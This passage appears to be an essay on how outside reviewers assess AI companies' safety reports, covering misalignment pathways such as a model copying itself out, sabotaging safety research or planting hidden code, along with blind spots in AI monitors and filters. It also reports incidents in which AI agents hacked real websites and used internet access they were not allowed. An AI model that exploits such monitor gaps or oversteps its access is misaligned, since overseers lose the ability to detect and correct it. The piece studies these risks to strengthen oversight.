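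A METR staff member tested Anthropic's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities missing from the company's own list, though Anthropic considered none of them as severe as those it already knew about. It would be useful to know whether the tester had seen that list first. If not, the number of new vulnerabilities and any overlap with the known ones would give a rough idea of how many remained undiscovered.

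### Disagreeing with a rating

Reviewers who start from a company's report do not always accept its conclusions. In November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is reached when AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had written that its research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

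This disagreement is some evidence against strong anchoring, although METR had far more information than the report's own verdict. It was also about a danger that Anthropic had already listed, and a reviewer can challenge every rating in a threat model without looking for dangers it omits.

The terms of the review also affect whether the public hears about an omitted hazard. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removal and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Without such a right, readers could not tell a hazard that reviewers found and the company withheld from one that nobody had found.

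### Eight pathways and everything else

The August report's section on misalignment covers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could do safety research badly in general or undermine particular projects. It could plant hidden code or training data that helps later models misbehave. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

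Anthropic addresses whatever the list leaves out in a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. It essentially argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the listed routes are the most important it could find, and that the risk from other routes is low. Some such claim is unavoidable, since nobody can assess a hazard they have not thought of. But its strength depends on how well the company searched, which is hard to judge from the finished list alone.

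Mowshowitz doesn't accept the claim. He finds concrete threat models helpful and the eight pathways reasonable, but worries that people who single out some threats will neglect others. He points out that the section focuses on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz argues that most of the harm in the events around that break-in was incidental, including accidental damage to OpenAI's training process. He also finds it odd that the report's core threat models don't include cyberattacks.

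Mowshowitz's most useful objection is that if a company designs its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, showing that they stop those eight is little evidence that they would stop a ninth. He would give the list more weight if the eight were a "held out test set", meaning threats that the people designing the safeguards had not specifically prepared for.

A company could get closer to such a test by having outsiders list pathways before they read its own. The overlap would also give an estimate of how many pathways both lists omit. Suppose the company lists 8, outsiders independently list 10, and 5 appear on both. The outsiders found 5 of the company's 8, so if they are equally good at finding the rest, their 10 should be about five-eighths of the total:

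10 ÷ (5 ÷ 8) = 16

The two lists contain 13 different pathways, which leaves about 3 that neither includes. If the outsiders read the company's list first, they might keep all 8 and add only 2. The same calculation would then give a total of 10, with nothing missing. Reading the list first would not only cost the outsiders some discoveries but also make the list look complete. (Even separate lists would tend to give too low a total, because some pathways are hard for anybody to think of.)

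Mowshowitz read Anthropic's list of eight pathways and still named threats outside it. That is encouraging, but he has written about the dangers of AI for years and came to the report with firm views about what it should cover. A reviewer new to the subject would have fewer ideas of their own to compare with the list, and nobody can tell what either reviewer would have written if they hadn't seen it.

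He is more willing to accept a fixed list for biological weapons, because making one involves a limited set of steps and bottlenecks. Yet the hazard missing from the February report was in this area. The steps in making a weapon may be easier to list than the ways someone could get around a company's filters.

### When people read only what an AI selects

The list of pathways also affects what Anthropic looks for day to day. AI monitors examine records of Claude's work inside the company for signs of deception, sabotage, weakened security or attempts to avoid monitoring, and for anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz would add a category for anything the monitor does not understand. People tend to neglect vague categories, as the fault tree experiment showed, so reviewers would probably need to set aside time for this one.

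The monitors also skip steps in which the model uses no tools, on the assumption that such steps cannot be dangerous. Mowshowitz objects that a model could use them to plan or to persuade someone. A threat model that omits a danger such as persuasion can therefore leave reviewers without the records that might show it happening.

A second set of AI filters then removes likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. In Anthropic's tests, these filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers cannot find the discarded problems by reading the remaining records more carefully. A reviewer with an AI-drafted threat model could still find hazards the draft missed, because they can examine the system itself.

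Reading some records at random would show whether the filters often discard problems, but would seldom catch a rare one. If one record in 10,000 contained a serious problem and researchers chose five of the 50 records they read each week at random, those five would turn up a serious problem about once every 2,000 weeks, or 38 years. Choosing the five from records that the first monitors flagged and the second filters removed would probably work much better, but it would not catch problems the first monitors had missed.

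Anthropic used a similar arrangement to check whether anyone had misused the unfiltered platforms. Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message people sent during the eleven months and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

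No group of people could have read 133 million exchanges, so the only practical option was to have an AI read them first. The result is reassuring to the extent that Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous conversations. Anthropic could test this by hiding known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the model flags.

Sometimes an incident at one company prompts another to look in a new place. Mowshowitz recounts that in 141,006 cases, an Anthropic model under evaluation had internet access it shouldn't have had, and that in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI led it to review its old records. Before opening the AI's draft, a reviewer could similarly go through other companies' incidents and ask whether each could happen in the system under review.
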